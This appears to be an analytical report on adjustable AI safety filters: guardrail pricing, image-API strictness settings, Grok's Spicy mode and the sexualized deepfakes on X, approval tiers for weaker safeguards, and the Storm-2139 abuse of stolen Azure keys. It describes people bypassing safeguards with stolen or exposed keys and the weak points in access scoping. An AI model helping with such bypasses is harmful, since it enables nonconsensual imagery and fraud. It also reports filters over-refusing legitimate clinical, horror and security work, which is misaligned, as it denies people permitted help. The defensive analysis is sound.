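Each enforced guardrail adds to the bill. AWS charges by text units and counts them separately for each guardrail and each safeguard in it. In AWS's example, 1,000 characters checked by three guardrails use three text units per safeguard.

Checking long prompts in full with several guardrails is expensive. Suppose a request contains 12,000 characters of reference documents and instructions, including a 300-character question. Three guardrails use 36 text units per safeguard to check the whole request, but three to check only the tagged question. Selective can therefore cut the cost of checking such prompts by more than 90%, which explains why AWS offers it despite the risk.

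Guardrail usage also counts against the calling account's quota, so a guardrail added by a central security team can cause a busy application in another account to reach its limit. AWS tells customers to check those limits before they enforce a guardrail.

False blocks are harder to plan for. The right thresholds depend on the application, so Sonrai Security suggests using the organisation-wide guardrail mainly against prompt injection and letting each application set its own filters for harmful content.

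That division suits a rule that applies the strictest setting. If the school company sets the violence filter to high for the whole organisation, its history teachers can't lower it from any account the policy covers. If the company sets it to low, the team that runs the pupils' chatbot can still raise it. The central guardrail should therefore contain only settings that every team can accept. The organisation could first run each new filter in report-only mode to count the ordinary requests it would have blocked. It can also attach different guardrails to different branches, though it would then have more settings to maintain.

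The benefit is hard to quantify. AWS says its guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images, which is the vendor's own best-case figure. The announcement doesn't give the test material or the share of harmless content that the guardrails blocked, and a filter can reach a high detection rate by blocking too much. Even at 88%, about one harmful item in eight would get through. Adding a second and third guardrail probably wouldn't help much if they use the same classifiers, which would tend to miss the same items.

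## Image generators that let the user choose the strictness

Several image services also let developers set how strictly to filter each request. Unlike current Gemini models, these services filter by default, so a developer who forgets the setting still gets a filter. In Grok, xAI's chatbot, end users can choose the strictness themselves through a preset called "Spicy".

### Settings in three image APIs

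Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image and video models, lets each request include a number called safety_tolerance. The strictest value is 0 and the default is 2. The highest value is 6 for the first generation of FLUX models, 5 for FLUX.2 and several editing tools, and 4 for FLUX 3 video. The service checks the prompt and any uploaded image, then the finished output. If either check fails, the caller gets a list of the categories involved, such as violence or sexual content, instead of an image.

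A request above the maximum returns an error, so an application that always sends 6 will stop working if its developer switches it to FLUX.2. The maximum sets the weakest filtering any customer can choose. It has dropped with each generation, but Black Forest Labs describes the numbers only as more or less aggressive filtering, so a 4 on the newest model may not be stricter than a 6 on the oldest.

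The company's instructions for this setting don't mention any approval requirement for the higher values or list any content that stays blocked at every value. Each API key belongs to a project, and the guide to keys doesn't describe a way to cap the tolerance a key can request. The guide warns that keys keep working after an administrator removes the team member who used them. The floor also applies only to the company's own service. Anyone can download the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] models and run them on a home computer without the service's checks.

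Resellers can also offer this setting. Cloudflare, which resells FLUX.2 [max], lets customers set the tolerance from 0 to 5, the same range that Black Forest Labs allows.

OpenAI offers only two levels. According to its *Image generation* guide, "auto" is the default and tries to limit some material that may be unsuitable for children, while "low" filters less. OpenAI checks all prompts and images against its content policy at both levels. An organisation may have to verify its identity before using the image models, but the guide mentions no further check for "low". The setting remained after OpenAI shut down the model gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026.

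Eachlabs is a company that hosts image models. Its *Safety Checker* describes a filter for sexual and other "not safe for work" material that runs by default. On some models, the caller can turn the filter off in the request. The ban on child sexual abuse material still applies when the filter is off, and Eachlabs may refuse or report any request, whatever the settings.

| Service | Range | Default | Who can choose the weakest value | What stays blocked |
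|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0 to 4, 5 or 6 | 2 | Any caller with a key | Not specified |
| OpenAI | auto or low | auto | Any caller with access to the image models | Content that breaks OpenAI's policy |
| Eachlabs | on or off | on | Any caller, on models with the switch | Child sexual abuse material |

In all three cases, a customer can prevent end users from choosing the strictness by having its own server send a fixed value. Stability AI, another maker of image models, lets a customer disable the default safeguards only after reviewing the customer's own moderation, according to its *Request to disable default safeguards*.

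### Grok's Spicy mode

xAI released Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, on 4 August 2025. A user could turn a generated image into a short video with one of four presets: Custom, Normal, Fun or Spicy. The Asia Business Daily's *No Safeguards Against Celebrity Deepfakes... Musk's AI Chatbot 'Grok' Sparks Controversy* describes Spicy as a mode that allowed adult images but blurred them automatically past a certain level of exposure. At first only paying subscribers could use Grok Imagine, but xAI opened it to everyone three days later.

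Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a letter from fifteen consumer and child-protection groups to US authorities, examines Grok's age check. On phones, Grok asked for the user's year of birth, with 2000 already filled in. On the web, it showed two buttons and highlighted the one for people aged 18 or over. Common Dreams quotes Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for The Verge, who found that the check appeared only once and asked for no proof.

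Weatherbed also reported that the first time she used Grok, it produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift, although she hadn't asked for nudity. She described the videos as fully uncensored, so the blurring evidently hadn't stopped them.

xAI did place one limit on Spicy that could protect other people. When the groups tested it on 11 August, Grok didn't offer the preset for real photos that users had uploaded. But this limit depended on where a picture came from and not on whom it showed. Grok could still generate a lifelike image of a celebrity and then animate that image in Spicy mode. The groups warned that xAI could remove the limit at any moment, and that doing so would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

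### The images on X

The surge in sexualized images came less than five months later, through a different feature. On X, the social network Musk also owns, users can address Grok in a public reply and get a public answer. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos, including by removing clothes, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports that Grok's output rose to nearly 600,000 images per day after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini.

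AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a non-profit that investigates online platforms, covers the start of this period. The group collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 of the resulting images between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by content. In 53% of the images, people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be under 18. Of the posts addressed to Grok, 95% were replies to someone else's post, which suggests that many users were altering pictures of other people.

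There are three other estimates of the scale. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) published an estimate that it called conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and sorted them using AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised. The group applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images.

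| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Estimate | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 3.0 million | 11,400 |

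The counts differ partly because they cover different people and different days. Chance explains very little of the gap. The margin of error for a random sample this size is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is some 30,000 images out of three million. The gap depends much more on how the AI-assisted sorting distinguished sexualised pictures from ordinary ones. None of the three counts separates images made without consent from the rest, although the high share of replies suggests that consent was often missing.

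The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, because it rests on only about 100 sampled images. Sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 18,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least 23,000" and calls the images child sexual abuse material. The figure is better read as a central estimate, and "sexualised" may cover more than the legal category does. Even 18,000 is a very large number for 11 days. Of the sexualised images of children in the sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

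### What Spicy mode did and didn't cause

The estimates above count images that Grok posted on X, where users needed only a picture and a few words. They didn't have to pick the Spicy preset, which was part of Grok Imagine. xAI's ordinary safeguards on X were too weak for everyone, so the wave of images in January is poor evidence about the effects of letting users choose the strictness.

The August videos are the clearest case of harm from Spicy itself, because Weatherbed chose the preset and got nudity she hadn't requested. It is unknown how often other people did the same, because Grok's app and website can produce images in private, and researchers who collect public posts can't count those.

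The material produced on Grok's own site and app in January may have been worse than what appeared on X. AI Forensics found that the share of images on X with minimally dressed people had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's site and app could still produce far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, the group was still finding Grok Imagine output that showed people it suspected were minors. It attributes this material to Grok Imagine as a whole, so it is unclear how much was made with the Spicy setting.

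### Restrictions and investigations

X limited the photo-editing feature to paying users on 9 January. Fewer people could use it, but it could still produce the same images. On 14 January, X added technical limits on edits that undress people. The New York Times reported that Grok then largely ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. These limits didn't apply to Grok's app or website.

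The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after X announced the new limits (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission followed on 26 January and the UK's data protection regulator on 3 February. Authorities in India, Malaysia and the United States also started inquiries.

Ofcom soon ran into a gap in its powers. The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with one another and search results. Ofcom explained in February that an image a chatbot creates in a private conversation usually falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the main requirement is an age check. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, where users choose Spicy. Since 6 February, a separate UK law has made it a crime for individuals to create an intimate image of someone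 without their consent, or to ask for one.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

In the October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom said the fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. It had not issued a provisional finding against X and planned another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

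The Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. It falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle studied X's three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely tied to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could add a generator with a weak safety tier and leave it out of its risk reports.

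The EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate such material since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems designed to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, Euronews (2026) reported.

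The second part of the ban matters more for adjustable filters, because a general image generator can violate it even if it wasn't built for abuse. Courts will probably have to decide whether measures count as reasonable under this part if the user can turn them down.

### A choice that affects someone else

The school software company in the earlier examples chooses the filter for its pupils, and parents will complain to it if that filter is too weak. Grok's users deal with xAI directly. If xAI lets them pick a weak tier, there is no company between them and xAI to enforce a stricter one.

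Spicy also isn't a downgrade in the TLS sense, because the user gets exactly the mode the provider meant to offer, without a stolen key or an altered request. The failure is in what the provider still allows in that mode.

The person in the picture faces the greatest risk but can't choose the filter setting. A woman whose photo someone alters may never have used Grok or accepted its terms. She may see the altered image if it appears under her own post on X, but she will probably never learn of one made privately in the app. The provider hears mostly from users, who complain when a filter blocks too much.

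An age check doesn't protect the woman shown in the videos either. It is meant to keep children from seeing adult material, and xAI's version did that badly. Even a perfect check would have confirmed that Weatherbed was an adult and let her make the same videos.

Stronger default safeguards seem to reduce abuse. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* points out that large-scale abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana has been far less visible. ChatGPT filters unsafe prompts before it generates anything, and Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. But those tools don't post their output publicly on a social network, so similar abuse would be harder to see. The fall in abuse on X after mid-January is better evidence, because the safeguards changed while the platform stayed the same.

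The Centre also found that a small group of prolific accounts on X was responsible for a substantial share of the abuse. Suspending those accounts could therefore reduce it considerably, even if some users find ways past the filter.

### The case for adult and artistic use

Many people have good reasons to want a weaker image filter, including painters who work from nudes and artists who need blood in horror scenes. On Google's developer forum, Thibault_Feuvrier reported that about half of his attempts to make horror images with Google's Imagen 3 ended in a safety error. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the image API refused requests even at the "low" setting, although the same requests always worked in ChatGPT. These are isolated complaints, but they resemble the false blocks that clinicians reported with text.

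An adult mode that shows only invented adults could be legal under the new UK and EU rules. UK law lets a chatbot produce pornography behind a proper age check, and the EU's ban covers material that involves children or lacks consent, not nudity in general.

A single strictness scale controls both how explicit an image may be and whom it may show. Someone who raises FLUX's tolerance to generate a battlefield scene isn't asking to make nude images of a neighbour. A provider could let users adjust explicitness and keep a fixed rule against sexual images of identifiable people.

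According to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, users can set the filter threshold in a request to Google's Imagen models and choose whether to allow people of all ages, only adults, or nobody. The "only adults" option includes celebrities, so the setting doesn't distinguish real people from invented ones. The Imagen 4 models allow all ages by default.

A fixed rule about real people would also have drawbacks. A filter that checks for known faces would miss most private individuals, and one that blocks sexual edits of any uploaded photo would also stop an adult from editing a picture of herself. To make an exception for her, the provider would have to confirm that she is the person in the photo, and would then hold her identity documents alongside her private images.

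## Approval processes for weaker filters

A provider can also check who a customer is before it allows weaker filtering, or leave that check to the customer. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do this in four main ways:

- Through its Limited Access review, Microsoft decides which Foundry customers can turn a filter partly or fully off.
- In Copilot Chat, Microsoft lets the customer's own administrator decide which employees can switch off harmful content protection.
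- Anthropic offers one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to paying customers in general. Claude Mythos 5.2 has weaker safeguards and is for approved security and life science teams.
- OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for approved security work through Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak.

Two of the four approval processes concern cybersecurity because the skill that helps a defender find and fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's general models block most cyber work for this reason, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

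### Who can apply

Microsoft accepts requests to turn filters off only from customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. A small company can therefore be ineligible whatever its reasons, like the young games company that couldn't get Google's BLOCK_NONE setting. Microsoft presumably knows its managed customers better, but having an account manager is weak evidence of how carefully a company will use an unfiltered model.

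Anthropic and OpenAI also accept individuals, though only for their lowest tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
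| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

OpenAI has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work. Daybreak Red, which is for simulated attacks and advanced vulnerability research, is open only to organisations, with a few existing exceptions.

Employers judge which employees need the Copilot switch, and employees don't apply to Microsoft for it. In *INFO*, the blogger kurtsh (2026) lists medical staff among the intended users and says the switch is available in Microsoft's commercial and government clouds.

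### What the companies check

Microsoft mentions "additional eligibility criteria and requirements" for its guardrail review but doesn't list them. A Microsoft moderator gave some idea of them in a forum answer to Müller, the developer whose software for psychologists kept triggering the self-harm filter. In that answer, which is not a published standard, the moderator wrote that for clinical uses Microsoft generally expects a signed agreement on health data, verified logins for clinicians, audit logs, documented patient consent and limits on who can see unmoderated text.

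Anthropic publishes far more detail. Applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity or business, describe their security work and, if they are organisations, attest to basic account security. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks, control over staff devices and phishing-resistant login methods.

They need outside evidence too. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without these has to show that:

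- it registered as a business at least a year ago
- it publishes information about its testing services
- at least two of its testers hold offensive security certifications
- it has a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. A company's attestation that it ran background checks is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't easily confirm that it did.

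OpenAI sends organisations through a business check run by the identity company Persona and then reviews their eligibility itself, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Individuals need a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key, which is a small device that confirms a login.

The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including that its main business is outside defence, that Anthropic can't confirm its identity, or that someone could legally compel it to hand over access. Anthropic also takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the model's capabilities.

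OpenAI seems less worried about such customers. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) includes defence and law enforcement organisations among its approved users. Anthropic doesn't exclude governments either. It has a route for government red teams, and its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified US public sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2. So two careful reviewers could reach different decisions about the same police contractor.

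### What approval unlocks

The Copilot switch is the narrowest. According to Microsoft, it affects text about sex, violence, hate, self-harm and fairness, but not images, and it applies to one conversation. An employee who turns protection off can't turn it back on in that conversation, so if a detective moves on to an unrelated task there, the filter remains off. Every new conversation starts with protection on.

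Fable and Mythos handle sensitive requests differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when a safeguard flags a request to Fable, an older model usually answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Developers using the API must set up this fallback themselves. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, so a security researcher probably ran into them much more often.

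TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for Mythos as for Fable, so the main barrier is approval rather than money. Approval through the cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, and biologists must apply to a separate programme. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

OpenAI's tiers show how little a weaker filter may achieve without a change to the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login check or combining several flaws into one attack:

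| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused almost everything. The large jump came from GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. This test contained only advanced requests, so Blue may well help more with routine defensive work. But for advanced requests, a Blue credential in the wrong hands would be much less dangerous than a Red one.

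OpenAI has since limited Blue further. Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra keep the standard safeguards unless the customer has Red access. A Blue customer that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to one of these models therefore gets stricter safeguards.

### From an approved organisation to a single request

Companies approve whole organisations for weaker filtering, but filters act on individual requests, so someone must also decide which of the organisation's people and programs get the weaker tier. Schemes differ in how precisely they let someone make that choice.

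| Scheme | Smallest unit an administrator can choose | Who gets the weaker tier | Does the caller have to ask for it each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft guardrails | A deployment | Anyone who can call the deployment | No |
| Copilot switch | An employee | That employee | Yes, in each conversation |
| Claude Console (API) | A workspace | The workspace's members and API traffic | No |
| Claude Team plan | The whole organisation | Every user | No |
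| OpenAI API | A project | Any user or program with the project's key | Yes for newer models, no for some older ones |

For Microsoft guardrails, an approval may apply more widely than the first row shows, because the x-policy-id header may let callers use the unfiltered configuration on other deployments too.

Suppose a bank has a security team of 12 and a public chatbot, and runs both through one OpenAI organisation. When OpenAI approves the bank for Daybreak, nothing changes at first, because the tier is off by default. A request then gets the weaker safeguards in three steps:

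1. An owner of the bank's OpenAI organisation switches the tier on for one project. This can't be the default project, and being the owner of the project alone isn't enough.
2. A person or program sends a request with a key from that project.
3. The request asks for the tier in a field called access_programs.cyber.

Any program with the project's key passes the second step. If a developer runs the chatbot from the security team's project, the chatbot has the same access as the team. OpenAI forbids customer-facing use of Daybreak and tells customers to keep such traffic out of the project, but it describes no check that would recognise the chatbot's traffic.

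The third step could catch this mistake. With earlier models, a request that left the field out got the highest tier available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets the standard safeguards, so the bank's chatbot would stay protected unless somebody wrote the tier into its code. In 2024, Google changed its default in the opposite direction, towards less filtering.

The field doesn't stop someone with a copied key, who can write the tier's name just as the security team does. Its advantage over Microsoft's header is that a request can't obtain a tier the owner hasn't switched on for that project. For its most capable cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, which makes a copied key much less useful.

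Anthropic relies more on limiting who has access. In the Claude Console, an administrator assigns the approved tier to a workspace other than the default one and adds the people who need it. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, if an organisation exceeds its seat limit, its assigned workspaces lose access until the number falls again. Every organisation administrator takes up a seat, so a company with Specialized Access and six administrators has 19 seats left for its testers. The limit helps keep access from spreading unnoticed, but adding one person too many can interrupt work for everyone in the assigned workspaces.

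Anthropic is also phasing out API keys in the programme. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random point in its life would work for another three and a half days on average. After that date, software must log in through the customer's own identity system, which issues short-lived credentials. The two higher tiers already require customers to disable API keys in the Console, but Anthropic's application instructions for those tiers still ask organisations to attest that they replace keys every seven days.

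The Team plan has no such divisions. If a 40-person company on that plan gets Defense Access for its one security analyst, the other 39 employees get it too. Anthropic offers Team customers only the lowest tier, which limits the possible harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used to apply approvals more broadly. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a customer published in September, Anthropic said it had already adjusted the safeguards for the customer's whole account. In October, approval still automatically covered every workspace on some linked cloud accounts, but an administrator now has to turn the tier on for each linked account. OpenAI used to tell customers with public applications to reserve a separate organisation or workspace for approved work, and has since added the controls for individual projects.

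### Passing the weaker tier on to clients

A security firm may want to use its approved access for clients whom the provider has never reviewed. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product, and its rules depend on how close the client gets to the model:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the client receives only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
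- In a constrained product, clients use software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications at the Defense tier, provided that it can retain the data.
- In any other product, for example one where clients write their own prompts, the firm can't yet use its approved access.

A client who can write prompts to a model with weaker safeguards has much of the access that the approval process was meant to control, even if the client never holds an access key.

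OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which security companies build OpenAI's cyber models into their products and services. By September, the companies had announced more than 35 of these. People can therefore benefit from the models without applying to OpenAI, and how much they can ask the models to do depends largely on each partner's design.

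### Monitoring and withdrawal

Approving a client means predicting how it will behave, so a provider needs a way to find out if the prediction was wrong. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. On Amazon Bedrock, which doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings, Anthropic limits the programme to customers already exempt from data retention.

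Microsoft customers can also apply to change abuse monitoring. The form is separate from the one for guardrails, and the criteria are stricter for some advanced models. A customer that gets both approvals has weakened two of the three layers of protection and relies mostly on the third, the model's trained refusals. There can be good reasons for this, such as handling confidential patient records, but it makes it harder for Microsoft to notice misuse of the weaker filter.

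Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. Under OpenAI's contract, the customer is responsible for everything anyone does with the approved credentials and must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. If use that breaks the terms harms someone else, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs and the usual limits on liability don't apply, which gives customers a strong reason to keep track of their credentials.

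An individual can lose Daybreak access by turning off the required account protection or removing their only qualifying security key. They then have to verify their identity again and reapply.

Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found an error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologised. It told those users to reapply under the current rules but didn't guarantee approval. Support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

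In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 over national security concerns. About two weeks later, The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reported that the government had let Anthropic release the model to more than 100 American organisations. Anthropic and the government jointly review every new application to the Specialized Access programme.

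Outsiders can't tell how strict any of these reviews are. OpenAI said in September that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces used Daybreak, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't appear to have published figures on how many applied, were refused or later lost access. The 2,000 could be nearly all the applicants or a small fraction of them. OpenAI also hasn't said how many accounts its verification error affected.

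### The cost of a refusal

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Even two days is a long time for a security team dealing with an intrusion, so organisations that might need access should apply in advance.

Published accounts of longer waits come from individuals and can't show how common the problem is. Müller had asked Microsoft for an exception before he posted in November 2025. Support staff told him they had forwarded the request, but he saw no change, and he wrote that his company would have to switch providers if the blocks continued. The Microsoft moderator suggested that clinicians review each transcript and send only approved or redacted sections to the model, which would use some of the time the software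 was meant to save. Neither of the two people who replied mentioned that Microsoft accepts such requests only from managed customers and eligible programmes.

A team building a content moderation tool with Gemini tried to follow Google's guidance to turn the filters off so that they wouldn't interfere with its work. The team chose BLOCK_NONE, but learned that Google restricts that setting and couldn't find a way to request access in Google's console, so it asked in public. It also wasn't sure whether the OFF setting needed approval, although OFF was already the default. Clearer documentation would have solved at least part of the problem without any review.

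Complaints from security workers are more widespread. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic itself has acknowledged the problem in biology and chemistry. It told scientists in these fields that they would be limited to its Opus models for now because Fable blocked professional research.

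A more accurate filter can spare many people the need to apply for a weaker one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People could then ask about their lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks, without proving who they were. Virologists and drug developers still needed approval because their ordinary work can look the same as weapons development.

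## Stolen and exposed keys

A provider may review an organisation carefully before approving weaker filters, but afterwards it usually identifies the organisation only by its API key, which someone else can copy.

### The Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited content with the Azure OpenAI Service, which is now part of Foundry. Microsoft concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several paying customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

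Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. A judge authorised the company to seize a website the group relied on, as Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

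Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes three roles in the group, which it calls Storm-2139. Creators built the tools, providers adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels, and users generated the images. Microsoft withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

According to the complaint, the group generated thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. The requests drew on the account balances of the customers who owned the keys. Some users may only have wanted free use of a model. Three of the users in the complaint don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms.

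Microsoft claims statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, as an alternative to its actual losses, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million in statutory damages. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described a service with more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft says several such emails came from suspected members who were trying to blame one another.

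The complaint dates the fraud from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, so it continued for about seven weeks after Microsoft first noticed it. The complaint doesn't explain why, but the group may have held more keys than Microsoft identified at first. Microsoft says the abuse would have lasted longer if it hadn't invalidated and replaced the stolen credentials.

Microsoft said in its public statement that the group's members collected exposed credentials from public sources, but said in its complaint that the precise method is unknown for at least some of the keys. The difference matters to customers because they can avoid publishing a key but may not be able to prevent its theft from a private system.

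Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a judgment or an arrest. Its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists cases up to June 2026, mentions only the seizure of the group's domains. The same list reports prison sentences in Egypt for a phishing group that Microsoft acted against a month earlier.

### What the complaint blames

The group also circumvented Microsoft's safeguards by technical means. The complaint attributes the harm to this circumvention and the stolen keys, not to the victims' filter settings. It mentions only as background that approved customers can fully control their filters, and it never says that a victim had this approval or had weakened a filter.

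The case shows that strangers used and resold other people's access for weeks, but not that they obtained or needed a weaker tier. They probably couldn't have used the x-policy-id header, since Microsoft's guide to content filters still didn't mention it in March 2025.

These allegations also come from only one side. Microsoft has a reason to stress deliberate circumvention, because the other explanations are that a customer's settings were too lax or that Microsoft's own filters missed the images. A weak setting could have contributed even if the complaint doesn't mention one.

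### Google keys that also opened Gemini

The keys in the Storm-2139 case were secrets that gave access to AI models from the start. In February 2026, the security company Truffle Security reported on Google keys that were neither secret nor meant for AI. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how they became credentials for Gemini:

1. A developer creates a key for a service such as Google Maps and puts it in a public web page, as Google's instructions say. The key tells Google which project to bill.
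2. Years later, a colleague turns on the Gemini API in the same project, perhaps for an internal prototype.
3. The old key now works for Gemini too, and Google doesn't warn anyone.

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of roughly 700 tebibytes of public web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that also worked for Gemini. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

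Someone with such a key could read files the owner had uploaded through the Gemini API, run up the owner's bill or use up their quota. The count includes every key found to be open to abuse, whether or not anyone abused it.

The true number was probably higher, because the search covered one archive of web pages and no phone apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the security firm Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them. Those nearly 99,000 apps contained only about 35,000 different keys, so many apps must have shared keys. But Quokka's figures include all Google keys and don't show how many worked for Gemini.

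Developers later told Truffle Security about unexpected charges, according to its *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). A small business owner in Canada reported a $10,000 bill, and another developer reported a $1 million bill. A third developer, writing on Reddit, described $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft. These are the victims' own accounts, but they show that a stolen key can be expensive even if the thief never generates anything harmful.

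### Google's response

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the keys were working as intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites. Google then began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini while it worked on a lasting fix.

The larger changes came in 2026:

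- On 7 May, Google started blocking dormant keys.
- On 19 June, the Gemini API stopped accepting keys with no restrictions, Google announced. An unrestricted key works for every service that its project has turned on.
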